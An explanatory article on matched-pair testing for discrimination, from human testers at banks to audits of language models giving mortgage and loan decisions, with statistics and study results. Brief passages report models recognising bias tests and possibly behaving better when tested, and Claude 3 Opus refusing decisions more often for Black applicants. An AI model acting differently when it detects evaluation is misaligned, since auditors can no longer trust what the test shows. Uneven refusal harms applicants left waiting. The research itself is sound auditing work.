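A coordinator writes a profile for each tester, with an income, savings, a credit score and the loan or home the tester wants. The two profiles are similar but not identical, because a loan officer who hears the same story twice in a week may become suspicious. In tests of lenders, the Black tester usually gets slightly better finances, so that finances can't explain worse treatment. The testers rehearse their parts and sometimes make a practice visit. They then go to the same office at different times, and each fills in a standard form separately afterwards. Some also secretly record the conversation, where state law allows, so that a coordinator can check the form.

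One tester in a pair often does better for reasons unrelated to race. The agent may be in a hurry when the second tester visits, or may have let a flat since the first visit. Researchers therefore count mismatches in both directions. The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the white tester did better, and the net measure subtracts the share in which the other tester did better. If white testers hear about more flats in 30% of pairs and Black testers do in 20%, the gross measure is 30% and the net measure is 10%.

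Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, used this method for HUD in more than 8,000 paired tests across 28 metropolitan areas. Agents rarely refused to see minority testers, but they told most groups about fewer homes and showed them fewer:

| Testers | Homes they heard about, compared with white testers | Homes they saw, compared with white testers |
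|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Credit came up in some of the visits. One agent refused to meet a Black tester until she had talked to a lender about prequalification, but gave the white tester an appointment without raising the subject.

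HUD's earlier national studies gave more weight to the gross measure. Turner and colleagues preferred the net measure because 25 years of analysis suggested that the gross one includes a lot of chance variation. Their neighbourhood figures show how much the choice can matter. When agents showed white buyers whiter neighbourhoods than their Black or Asian partners saw, the difference averaged about 17 percentage points. But agents also did the reverse, by 14 or 15 points, and the difference across all tests was less than 2 points. However, the net measure can hide discrimination if some agents favour white customers and others favour Black customers, because the two cancel out.

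The study probably understates discrimination, because all the testers were clearly well qualified and other research has found worse treatment of borderline applicants. It also covered only the first inquiry, before anyone applied for a home or a loan.

### Two tests of lenders

In 2013 the CFPB sent pairs of testers to BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank, at what the Justice Department later said were six branches in three states. The testers posed as first-time home buyers. Both members of a pair saw the same loan officer within ten days, and the Black tester had a higher credit score, a higher income, less debt and a larger deposit. The Justice Department and the CFPB described four of the branches in the complaint they filed in 2016:

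| Branch | What the officer told the white tester | What the same officer told the Black tester |
|---|---|---|
| Madison, Alabama | With a score of 622, she qualified for every programme because the minimum was 620 | With a score of 625, she should probably take a government-insured loan because lenders normally wanted 640 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Call back if she found a house for $235,000 | Call back if she found a house for $210,000 |
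| Memphis, Tennessee | Debt payments could reach 52% or so of income | Debt payments could reach 50% of income |
| Tupelo, Mississippi | Names of three estate agents and advice on where to look, without being asked | No names, and no advice on where to look even when she asked |

The Madison officer also told the Black tester that the most she could afford for a home was $5,000 less than the figure given to the other tester, although her deposit was $3,500 larger. None of this was a refusal, and neither woman could have known what the other had heard. A chatbot could easily make the same mistakes.

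Four pairs are too few for a statistical test, and a loan officer may misremember a minimum score. The pairs were persuasive because the same officer gave the better-qualified customer the worse answer within days, and because other evidence supported them. The agencies had an analysis of loan files in which the bank turned down Black applicants for ordinary mortgages 2.2 times as often as it would have if they had been white, and a recording of a manager telling staff to reject minority applicants faster. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau And Department Of Justice Action Requires Bancorpsouth* describes the case as the Bureau's first use of testers to support a claim of discrimination. BancorpSouth settled for $10.6 million, including $2.78 million for Black customers it had refused or overcharged, $4 million for loan subsidies in Memphis and a $3 million penalty.

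A later project used enough pairs to calculate averages. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) reports on 50 pairs of Black and white testers who visited 50 branches of 23 large banks in Virginia and New York in 2023. They posed as small business owners and asked for a loan or a line of credit. Each visit lasted about half an hour, and the tester then answered more than 70 questions about it.

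Bank staff discussed the requested products with nearly every tester. But they brought up other products, such as business credit cards, with 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers. In one pair, both testers asked for business credit, but an employee directed the Black tester to a credit line secured by the tester's home and recommended a business credit line to the white tester. Staff told 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers that the bank was interested in their application. On a 16-point scale of encouragement, white testers averaged 9.56 and Black testers 8.80. The tests found no reliable difference in basic politeness, requests for information or follow-up calls.

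With 50 pairs, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 to 20 percentage points. It also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only one of the main results, the one about unrequested products, would stay below the usual 5% threshold.

To look for a wider pattern, the CFPB counted the survey questions on which each group did better. White testers did better on 48 and Black testers on 10, with four ties. If the questions were independent, chance alone would almost never produce so uneven a split. But one friendly or unfriendly employee affects many answers about the same visit, so the count is weaker evidence of a wider pattern than it would be with independent questions.

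### From testers to prompts

Prompts remove several of these problems. Two prompts can be identical except for a name, while two testers never behave in quite the same way. A researcher can also ask a model the same question 20 times to see how much the answers vary, which isn't possible with a loan officer. Testing with prompts is also cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected about 58,000 answers in November 2026 and paid less than $15 for the ones from commercial services.

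A study of medical decisions provides a good template for tests of credit advice. Researchers asked 17 language models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to offer an opioid. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and the researchers compared the other seven with the version about a white man. They ran some models in more than one configuration, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations.

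The cases have to require a judgment from the model. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models they tried repeated that number in 61% to 100% of answers, which can't show bias. A mortgage prompt that says "my bank told me I can borrow $220,000" would have the same flaw. Easy cases also make bias hard to detect. On one set of cases, nine of 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other patient could be offered one much more often. A test of credit advice therefore needs plenty of borderline borrowers, like the Houston care worker with her score of 660. Its wording should follow questions that people have actually asked, including vague ones.

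The tester then adds the protected characteristic to each case, either as a label ("I'm a Black woman") or through a name. Each group needs more than one name. Young and Matthews used two per group in their first study, where Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost the whole difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than he did on the ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than the other white man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the effect of his name could have been mistaken for an effect of race. The differences are small and the researchers did not test them formally, but adding names takes little effort.

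Whoever runs the test should also check that the model identifies the race and gender each name is meant to signal. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 20 names for each combination of race and sex, and separately asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. In an earlier study with people, Turner and colleagues had coders guess each tester's race from a name, a voice and a photograph. Testers whose race was easy to identify faced more discrimination.

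Each version needs several runs. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, and using the same seed for both halves of a pair can remove some of the noise. But Young and Matthews found that sharing a seed made no difference in half of the 22 configurations that accepted one, and consumer chatbots generally don't offer seeds.

A positive control shows whether the test can detect a difference in advice. The tester changes a fact that ought to matter, such as cutting the credit score from 660 to 560 or adding two missed payments, and checks that the advice changes. If it doesn't, equal answers for "Emily" and "Lakisha" mean little, because the model may be giving everyone the same stock reply. Controls also help readers judge how serious a name effect is, for example if changing the name has as much effect as taking 20 points off the credit score. Swapping one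 name for another from the same group is a negative control, which shows how much difference names make when the group stays the same.

### Reading the results of 500 pairs

Suppose a tester runs 500 pairs of mortgage questions and records whether the chatbot tells each borrower to apply or to wait. "Emily" and "Lakisha" each stand for several names, and all the figures are invented:

| | "Lakisha" should apply | "Lakisha" should wait |
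|---|---|---|
| "Emily" should apply | 340 pairs | 40 pairs |
| "Emily" should wait | 20 pairs | 100 pairs |

The chatbot tells "Emily" to apply in 380 pairs, or 76%, and "Lakisha" in 360, or 72%. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, ignores the 440 pairs with matching answers and asks whether the other 60 lean one way. The statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of mismatch, divided by their total:

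(40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 400 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7

If names made no difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and 6.7 or more about one time in 100. The net difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had treated the 1,000 answers as two unrelated groups, the gap would have been 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily have explained it.

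The number of mismatches on its own is much weaker evidence. If identical reruns disagree 10% of the time, a model that ignored names completely would still produce about 50 mismatches in 500 pairs, and 60 is not far above that. But those mismatches should split about evenly, because when both prompts have the same chance of a favourable answer, "yes, then no" is exactly as likely as "no, then yes". With 60 mismatches, each direction should get 30 on average, give or take about four, and a split of 40 to 20 is well outside that range.

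McNemar's test can also miss a model that reacts to names without consistently favouring either group. If 120 pairs mismatched and split 60 to 60, the statistic would be zero, even though a mismatch rate of 24% would be far above the noise floor. Gemma 3 may have shown this pattern on a small scale. When the prompt stated race and sex, its pain rating changed in 10.5% of pairs with different patients and in 8.3% of identical reruns, and the changes went in both directions.

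The tester has to measure the noise floor in the same way as the mismatches. Ministral 3, an open model from the French company Mistral, changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1% of identical reruns with new seeds. In pairs with different patients, it changed the decision 7.6% of the time when the pair shared a seed and 18.8% of the time when the seeds differed. Only the second rate is comparable with the floor, and it is slightly higher. The floor also varies from one kind of decision to another, so a single figure isn't enough for a whole test.

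All these calculations assume 500 independent pairs. Suppose the tester wrote 50 borrower profiles and ran each one ten times under each name. Two borderline borrowers whose ten pairs all favoured "Emily" could account for the entire net difference of 20. The fair method is to average the ten pairs for each borrower and then compare the 50 averages. Even if the other 48 borrowers showed no net difference, the 4-point gap would again be only 1.4 times its standard error. Extra runs measure the model's answers to these 50 borrowers more precisely, but they provide no information about how it would answer other borrowers.

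Young and Matthews faced this limit in their first study, which had only six cases. Even if names make no difference, all six cases will lean the same way by chance about 3% of the time. Comparing seven kinds of patient requires a stricter threshold than that, so six cases could not meet it even if they all leaned the same way. They added 50 cases written by a clinician and based their main conclusions on those.

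When a test finds no gap, its report should state the smallest gap it could have found. A common standard is the gap the test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For 500 independent pairs with 60 mismatches, that gap is 4.3 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 2 points with the same mismatch rate would take about 2,350 pairs.

To show that a model treats groups alike, a tester must choose a margin in advance and show that the likely range of the gap lies within it. Young and Matthews could do this easily for pain ratings, where every gap was well under one point. But with only six cases, they could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate for strong opioids. With the 50 cases, 229 of 238 gaps in how often an opioid was offered were within 10 points of zero, but only 170 were within 5 points. For credit advice, 10 points would be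 a generous margin, since a lender may have millions of customers.

Large audits also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 looked significant on their own, but none did after a correction for the whole study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

Answers varied far more between models than between patients. One model recommended the high dose to the white man in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3, run on different systems and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. A lender therefore needs to test the exact setup its customers use, including the system prompt, and test again whenever that setup changes. It should also finalize its hypotheses before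 testing, unlike Young and Matthews, who finalized theirs after seeing the first results.

### What names, labels and short prompts leave out

Names carry information about class, age and region as well as race. If a chatbot gives "Lakisha" worse advice, it may be reacting to an assumption that she is poor. The advice is just as bad for her either way, but the distinction could matter to a court deciding whether the lender treated her differently because of race. Using names from a range of backgrounds and testing more than one kind of signal both help. Young and Matthews report that Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals of the same group over 14.8 million prompts and found that the signals changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and sometimes in opposite directions.

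Labels are clear, but few people state their race when they ask about a mortgage. A label may also suppress bias that a model would otherwise show. In Young and Matthews' study, all six differences that favoured Black patients came from prompts that stated race rather than giving only a name. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared stated race with dialect.

A prompt that gives only a person's race can also miss a problem that appears in a fuller request. Samad and colleagues first gave models only a home buyer's race, then added what the buyer wanted, such as a short commute, a low price or a walkable area. Usually, more models steered buyers when the prompt included these preferences. Recommendations changed least for white buyers and most for Hispanic buyers. A model may take "a safe area with a sense of community" to mean different places for different people.

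Most paired tests use one question and one answer, but people talk to chatbots at length, and the product may store information about them. Small differences can add up over a conversation. Suppose each discouraging reply leads 5% of the remaining users in one group and 7% in another to give up. After ten replies, 60% of the first group and 48% of the second are still asking, so the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 12. Neither Young and Matthews nor Gaebler and colleagues tested memory or long conversations. A tester could script the follow-up questions, or build up accounts with different histories before asking about a loan. But a fixed script doesn't adapt to each reply as a real user would.

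The answer format can also affect how much bias a test finds. Young and Matthews required short answers in fixed fields, which made scoring easy, but they acknowledge that this may have suppressed bias that free text would reveal.

The model may also recognise a bias test and behave better than usual. Tests with human testers carry the same risk, which is why the CFPB sent only one pair to each branch. A model that receives a single prompt in a new session cannot detect the other half of the pair, which makes the test harder to spot. But the names "Emily" and "Lakisha", both of which Young and Matthews used, come from a famous 2004 study of job applications that is probably in a model's training data. Their clinician-written cases had also been public since 2021, although their six original cases had not.

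Evidence that models respond differently when they recognise a test is indirect. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest that training meant to correct bias led models to slightly favour women and non-white applicants. Such training could affect every conversation or mainly those that resemble a test, and their experiment can't show which. Less familiar names, ordinary wording and signals placed within a longer message would make a test harder to recognise.

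### Why equal answers to a pair do not rule out disparate impact

A matched-pair test is designed to find different treatment of people who are otherwise alike, and Turner and colleagues describe their own study that way. The test is therefore well suited to claims of disparate treatment, but it cannot show disparate impact by itself because it holds constant the facts that neutral rules depend on.

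A system prompt might instruct a chatbot to tell everyone with a credit score below 640 to build credit first, and to encourage everyone else to apply. "Emily" and "Lakisha" have the same score in every pair, so they get the same answer, and 500 pairs produce no mismatches beyond the noise floor. But if 40% of the lender's Black customers and 20% of its white customers have scores below 640, the chatbot encourages 60% of the first group and 80% of the second to apply, an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. The paired test correctly shows that the chatbot ignores names, but it can't detect this gap.

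Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, made eight versions of each that differed in signs of race and sex, and had eight models rate them. Most of the models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The researchers ran further checks only on GPT-3.5, and the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or changed the job's location to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

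The researchers also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the original applications. A model that sees only these redacted files would pass any test based on names. But the adverse impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. The researchers therefore call name-based tests a conservative measure of disparate impact, because a model can still penalise people for a group membership it has inferred.

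Matching can remove the facts that cause a disparity. A college can reveal race or sex, so Gaebler and colleagues replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of names. But in the Earnest case the disparity came from the college itself, and a test that gave both members of each pair the same college would have missed it.

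A large effect in a paired test may have little impact on real users. If a chatbot favours "Emily" by 4 percentage points, but only a quarter of users reveal a name, the resulting gap among all users is about 1 point. Invented borrowers also don't have the same mix of incomes and credit scores as a lender's customers, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

Matched pairs can still provide part of the evidence for disparate impact if the tester changes a neutral factor instead of race. Suppose writing in African American English lowers a user's chance of being told to apply by 6 percentage points, and half of Black users but hardly any white users write that way. The dialect then accounts for a gap of about 3 percentage points between the groups. The tester can measure the 6-point effect with matched pairs but needs data on real users to find the share of each group that writes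 in the dialect.

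## Paired tests of models that decide on loans

Researchers have tested language models that decide on loans by giving them matched pairs of applications. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, in which Anthropic had its own model, Claude 2.0, make 70 different decisions, including whether to approve mortgages and credit cards. The model was more likely to say yes to women and to people described as non-white than to white men, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. Telling it that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced these differences. Later tests on mortgages found the opposite pattern for race.

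### A thousand mortgage applications and eight models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. They described the applicant as Black or white at each score, which produced six versions of each application. Every version also listed the income, debts, loan amount, property value and state. The model had to reply with only a 1 or a 0 for approval and an interest rate from a list.

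In the August 2025 version of the study, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical white applicants. It also suggested interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. Both gaps were wider for applicants with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. That higher rate would cost a Black borrower with an average-sized loan about $35,700 over 30 years.

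The researchers ran the same prompts on seven other models:

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 basis points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
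| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

Every model suggested higher rates for Black applicants, even Llama 3 8B, which had no approval gap because it approved every application. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4 had no approval gap, but its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had a large one.

Claude 3 Opus often refused to decide when the applicant was Black. After up to ten attempts, it gave a usable answer to 74% of those prompts and to nearly all the prompts about white applicants. If a lender passed the unanswered applications to its staff, Black applicants would wait longer for a decision, so a tester should count refusals as outcomes.

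The gaps also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-4 Turbo in July 2024, three months after the first run, the same prompts produced an approval gap of 13.5 percentage points and a rate gap of 44 basis points.

Gaps for other groups were smaller. Compared with applications that did not mention race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 12 basis points higher for Hispanic applicants, versus 30 higher for Black applicants. It suggested rates 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and did not treat men and women significantly differently.

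### Names, cities and no signal at all

US lenders may not use race in their decisions, so a real application is unlikely to show the model the applicant's race, but it will include a name and an address. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race label with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, and the interest rates it suggested were 10 basis points higher. Using the result for labels to predict the effect of names would overstate the approval gap more than sixfold.

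In another version, the researchers named the city in each state with the largest or smallest share of Black residents. In Georgia, for example, these were Stonecrest, which is 92% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10% Black. The model suggested rates 6 basis points higher in the city with the larger share, but the difference in approvals was not statistically significant. Cities are an imperfect signal of race because they also differ in wealth and house prices.

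To see what would happen if a lender removed every signal of race, the researchers took another 1,000 loans, all approved by real lenders, and used the borrowers' true credit scores. When the prompt didn't mention race, GPT-4 Turbo still suggested rates that averaged 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. Differences in credit score, debt and deposit explained most of this gap, and the remaining 5.5 basis points could have been due to chance. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, the gap was 68 basis points, and 43 remained after accounting for those differences.

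The 30-basis-point gap that appeared without any mention of race is the kind that a disparate impact claim would challenge but a matched-pair test cannot detect.

The paper also argues that risk does not justify the extra interest, because Black and white borrowers with similar finances were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. This evidence is weak because the margin of error on the difference was about eight percentage points either way, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

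### Where the figures of 120, 52 and 22 points come from

In the study's tests of GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. People often quote this figure as the study's overall finding, but it comes from that model alone. Raising the credit score by 61 points, one standard deviation, increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, while describing the applicant as Black reduced them by 8.5. Dividing 8.5 by 4.3 and multiplying by 61 gives about 120 points. The same calculation for interest rates gives about 30 credit score points.

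The 2025 version also reports averages across models. On average, Black applicants would need scores about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval and about 22 points higher to get the same rate. (One passage gives 24 points for the rate, but the published results for each model average 22.) The 2025 version still gives the earlier figure of 120 points for GPT-4 Turbo, as do the slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) prepared under the same title for a conference in January 2026. The approval gap varies widely by model, from roughly zero for GPT-4 to 120 points for GPT-4 Turbo.

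Estimates of how many credit-score points would offset the racial gap in approvals are fragile. They divide the gap by the effect of each point, which was small because GPT-4 Turbo approved over 90% of all applications. The effect also depended on race. An extra 61 points raised approvals by 1.9 percentage points for white applicants and by 6.7 for Black applicants. A Black applicant would therefore need about 77 more points to close the gap, whereas a white applicant's score would have to fall by about 270 points, more than the whole range tested. For interest rates, the same two calculations give 29 and 34 points, so that comparison is much more reliable.

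### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. With this instruction, the approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points.

A second instruction told the model to comply with ECOA and the "Fair Lending Act", although no federal statute has that name. It worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. White applicants' approvals fell by about 4 percentage points, and interest rates rose for both groups, by 18 basis points for white applicants and about 7 for Black applicants. The "no bias" instruction lowered interest rates for both groups, by 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants. Comparisons of instructions as possible less discriminatory alternatives therefore need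 to cover each group's outcomes as well as the gap between them.

The researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo, and only with prompts that stated race. A model that can follow an instruction to ignore a line reading "Race: Black" may not be able to ignore race it has inferred from a name. The gap that remained with the "no bias" instruction might also have been different in July, when the gap without the instruction was wider.

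### Changing the model from the inside

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five models that anyone can download and run. This let them fix the settings so that the same prompt always gave the same answer, and look inside the models. They asked the models to decide whether to approve a loan and to choose an interest rate, and allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as answers, so the models could not refuse.

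The simplest prompt described a Black or white man walking into a bank and gave only his credit score. A fuller one described a mortgage application with his income, debts, loan amount and deposit. Adding these details could reverse the racial gap in interest rates. Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, suggested rates for Black men that were 97 basis points lower than for white men with the simple prompt but 23 higher with the full one. Results could also differ between the rate and approval tasks. At low credit scores, Mistral v0.3 suggested higher rates for Black men but was more confident about approving them.

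With the full prompt, all five models charged Black applicants more, by an average of 5 to 32 basis points depending on the model. When the researchers replaced race with a university, the models charged graduates of Howard, a historically Black university, 1 to 16 basis points more than graduates of Brigham Young University. This comparison mixes race with religion, because nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon. The model's assigned role also affected the results. Mistral's gap was 14 basis points when the system prompt described it as a white loan officer and 7 when it described it as a Black one.

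The researchers then tried to reduce the gaps with control vectors. To make one, they fed a model pairs of sentences such as "A Black man was rejected for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. They recorded the model's internal activity for each sentence, subtracted one recording from the other within each pair, and extracted the main pattern in the differences. This pattern is the control vector, a list of numbers that represents how the model's internal activity changes when the race changes. While the model processed an application, they added or subtracted a small multiple of the vector at each stage.

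Control vectors reduced the differences by about a third on average across models and prompts. With the full prompt and stated race, the results were as follows:

| Model | Average difference in rate before | Average difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 basis points | 9.5 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 |

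These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried 21 strengths for each vector and kept the one with the smallest gap on the same 197 simulated applications they used to measure the improvement. Zero was one of the strengths, so the measured gap could hardly get worse. A fair test would use one set of applications to choose the strength and another to measure the gap.

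The researchers applied the vector to only one group's applications, choosing whichever group gave the better match. A lender that did this would also have a legal problem, because running a different model depending on the applicant's race is disparate treatment. In the paper's illustration, the gap closed because white applicants' rates rose to match Black applicants' rates. A lender could apply one vector to everybody, but the published reductions do not show how well that would work.

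### Whether an instruction only masks bias

Cook and Kazinnik argue that telling a model not to be biased may hide the bias without removing it. They compare this to asking a supplier for products labelled "defect-free" without inspecting the factory. They report no test of such an instruction, but the results from Bowen and colleagues are a partial check on the claim.

The instruction made GPT-4 Turbo's approvals equal, but Black applicants' interest rates stayed 14 basis points higher, so the model was still reacting to race. A lender that checked only approvals would have thought the problem was solved. This fits the masking argument, although a yes-or-no answer is also less sensitive than a rate, and a small remaining effect may not be enough to turn a yes into a no.

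On the other hand, the instruction removed 60% of the rate gap, and a borrower who gets a lower rate benefits whatever is going on inside the model. Control vectors also left gaps and reduced them by less on average, though the two studies used different models. Masking would matter in practice if the gap came back when something changed, such as the way the application signals race, the length of the file or the version of the model. Neither study tested its remedy under such changes.

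### Equal decisions with race still inside the model

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can hold information about race without using it in its decisions. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to approve or refuse each application by answering with a single letter.

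Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, and the difference was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the paired test would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that GPT-4 Turbo showed with names.

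One objection is that many of the applications were easy to decide. The researchers combined credit scores from 300 upwards with incomes of $40,000 to $150,000 and loans of $200,000 to $1 million, so many applicants had no realistic chance of approval whatever their name. As a more sensitive measure, the researchers also compared how strongly the model preferred one letter to the other, and found no meaningful gap at any credit score level either. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, also treated the two sets of names alike.

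The researchers then examined Gemma's internal processing. Gemma processes text through 48 layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers recorded these numbers at the last point before the answer, when the model has processed the whole application. For each of the 1,500 pairs, they subtracted the numbers for the white name from those for the Black name, and then they averaged the differences. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual applications and leaves the typical effect of changing the race that a name suggests.

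This average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then shrank to about 8 in the last. Even near its peak, it was only about 1% as large as the numbers it was calculated from. But pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, so the change of name alone did not fully explain it.

To test whether this information could affect decisions, the researchers took 32 applications with white names that Gemma had approved. They multiplied the average difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's activations at one layer. In layers 18 to 24, multiplying by 40 turned almost every approval into a refusal. Subtracting the difference for refused applications with Black names produced hardly any approvals. In Qwen2.5, the method mainly changed decisions on applications with Black names, and Llama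 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that training had taught the models to suppress the effect of race on their decisions but not to discard the information, and that auditors should test a model's internal activity as well as its answers. The first conclusion is plausible, but the experiment exaggerates how much the hidden information matters, because it multiplied the differences between names by 40 and no real applicant's name has an effect that large. A change that strong might disrupt the model until it gives its most common answer, which was refusal. Differences between names of the same race changed far fewer decisions, but they were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by 40 produced a weaker change. A stricter comparison would change the internal activity by an equal amount in an unrelated direction.

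Information about race inside a model is also not discrimination in itself. A model that drafts a letter has to process the applicant's name, and the law concerns how the lender treats her. But equal results with one prompt do not guarantee equal results with another, because the model could still use the information.

### Tests of newer models

Studies published in 2026 have mostly found small differences between names, and several found differences that favoured women or minorities. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name changed. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The test correctly measured disparities of known size that they had planted, so it could detect a gap. However, the models nearly always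 recognised an obvious test as a test, so it is unclear how they would behave with real applicants.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested job applications, not loans, but it included models released between February and April 2026 and used 24,024 pairs of CVs per model. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1 favoured Black applicants by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable difference.

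*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but never appeared in its stated reasoning, so a lender that read only that reasoning would miss them. In a loan approval task, five models favoured women in this way. Every such racial bias that the study detected, across loans and two other tasks, favoured the minority group. Some models' loan decisions also depended on the applicant's command of the language or formal tone.

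Tests that state the applicant's characteristics can still produce clear differences. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. One of its prompts asks the model to score an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, and states the applicant's race, sex, age and education, and whether they are a citizen of a Western country. A lender whose model rated applicants this way would have a legal problem, because the ban on disparate treatment also protects white men.

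The direction can change again when the model chooses a loan amount. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and other models how much to lend a business owner described mainly by their competence, kindness and honesty. Most of the models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman. Most also recommended about $2,000 to $14,000 more for a Jewish owner than for a Christian one, depending on the model.

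### Model generation, race signal and answer format

It would be easy to conclude from these studies that racial bias in loan decisions has almost disappeared since 2024. But the tests changed along with the models:

| Study | Models | Signal of race | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Label or name | Yes or no | Favoured non-white people, less strongly with names |
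| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Label | Yes or no, and a rate | Black applicants approved 8.5 percentage points less often, rates 35 basis points higher |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | Yes or no, and a rate | Black applicants approved 1.3 percentage points less often, rates 10 basis points higher |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Five open models from 2024 | Label | Rate | Rates 5 to 32 basis points higher for Black applicants |
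| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Name | Yes or no | No gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models | Name | Ratings and rankings | No significant gap |

In tests that used names, the approval gap was 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.1 for Gemma 3. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was 8.5 points when the test used labels, so most of the difference between that figure and Gemma 3's 0.1 comes from the change from labels to names. The two studies also used different loan applications, so better models may not explain all of the drop from 1.3 to 0.1.

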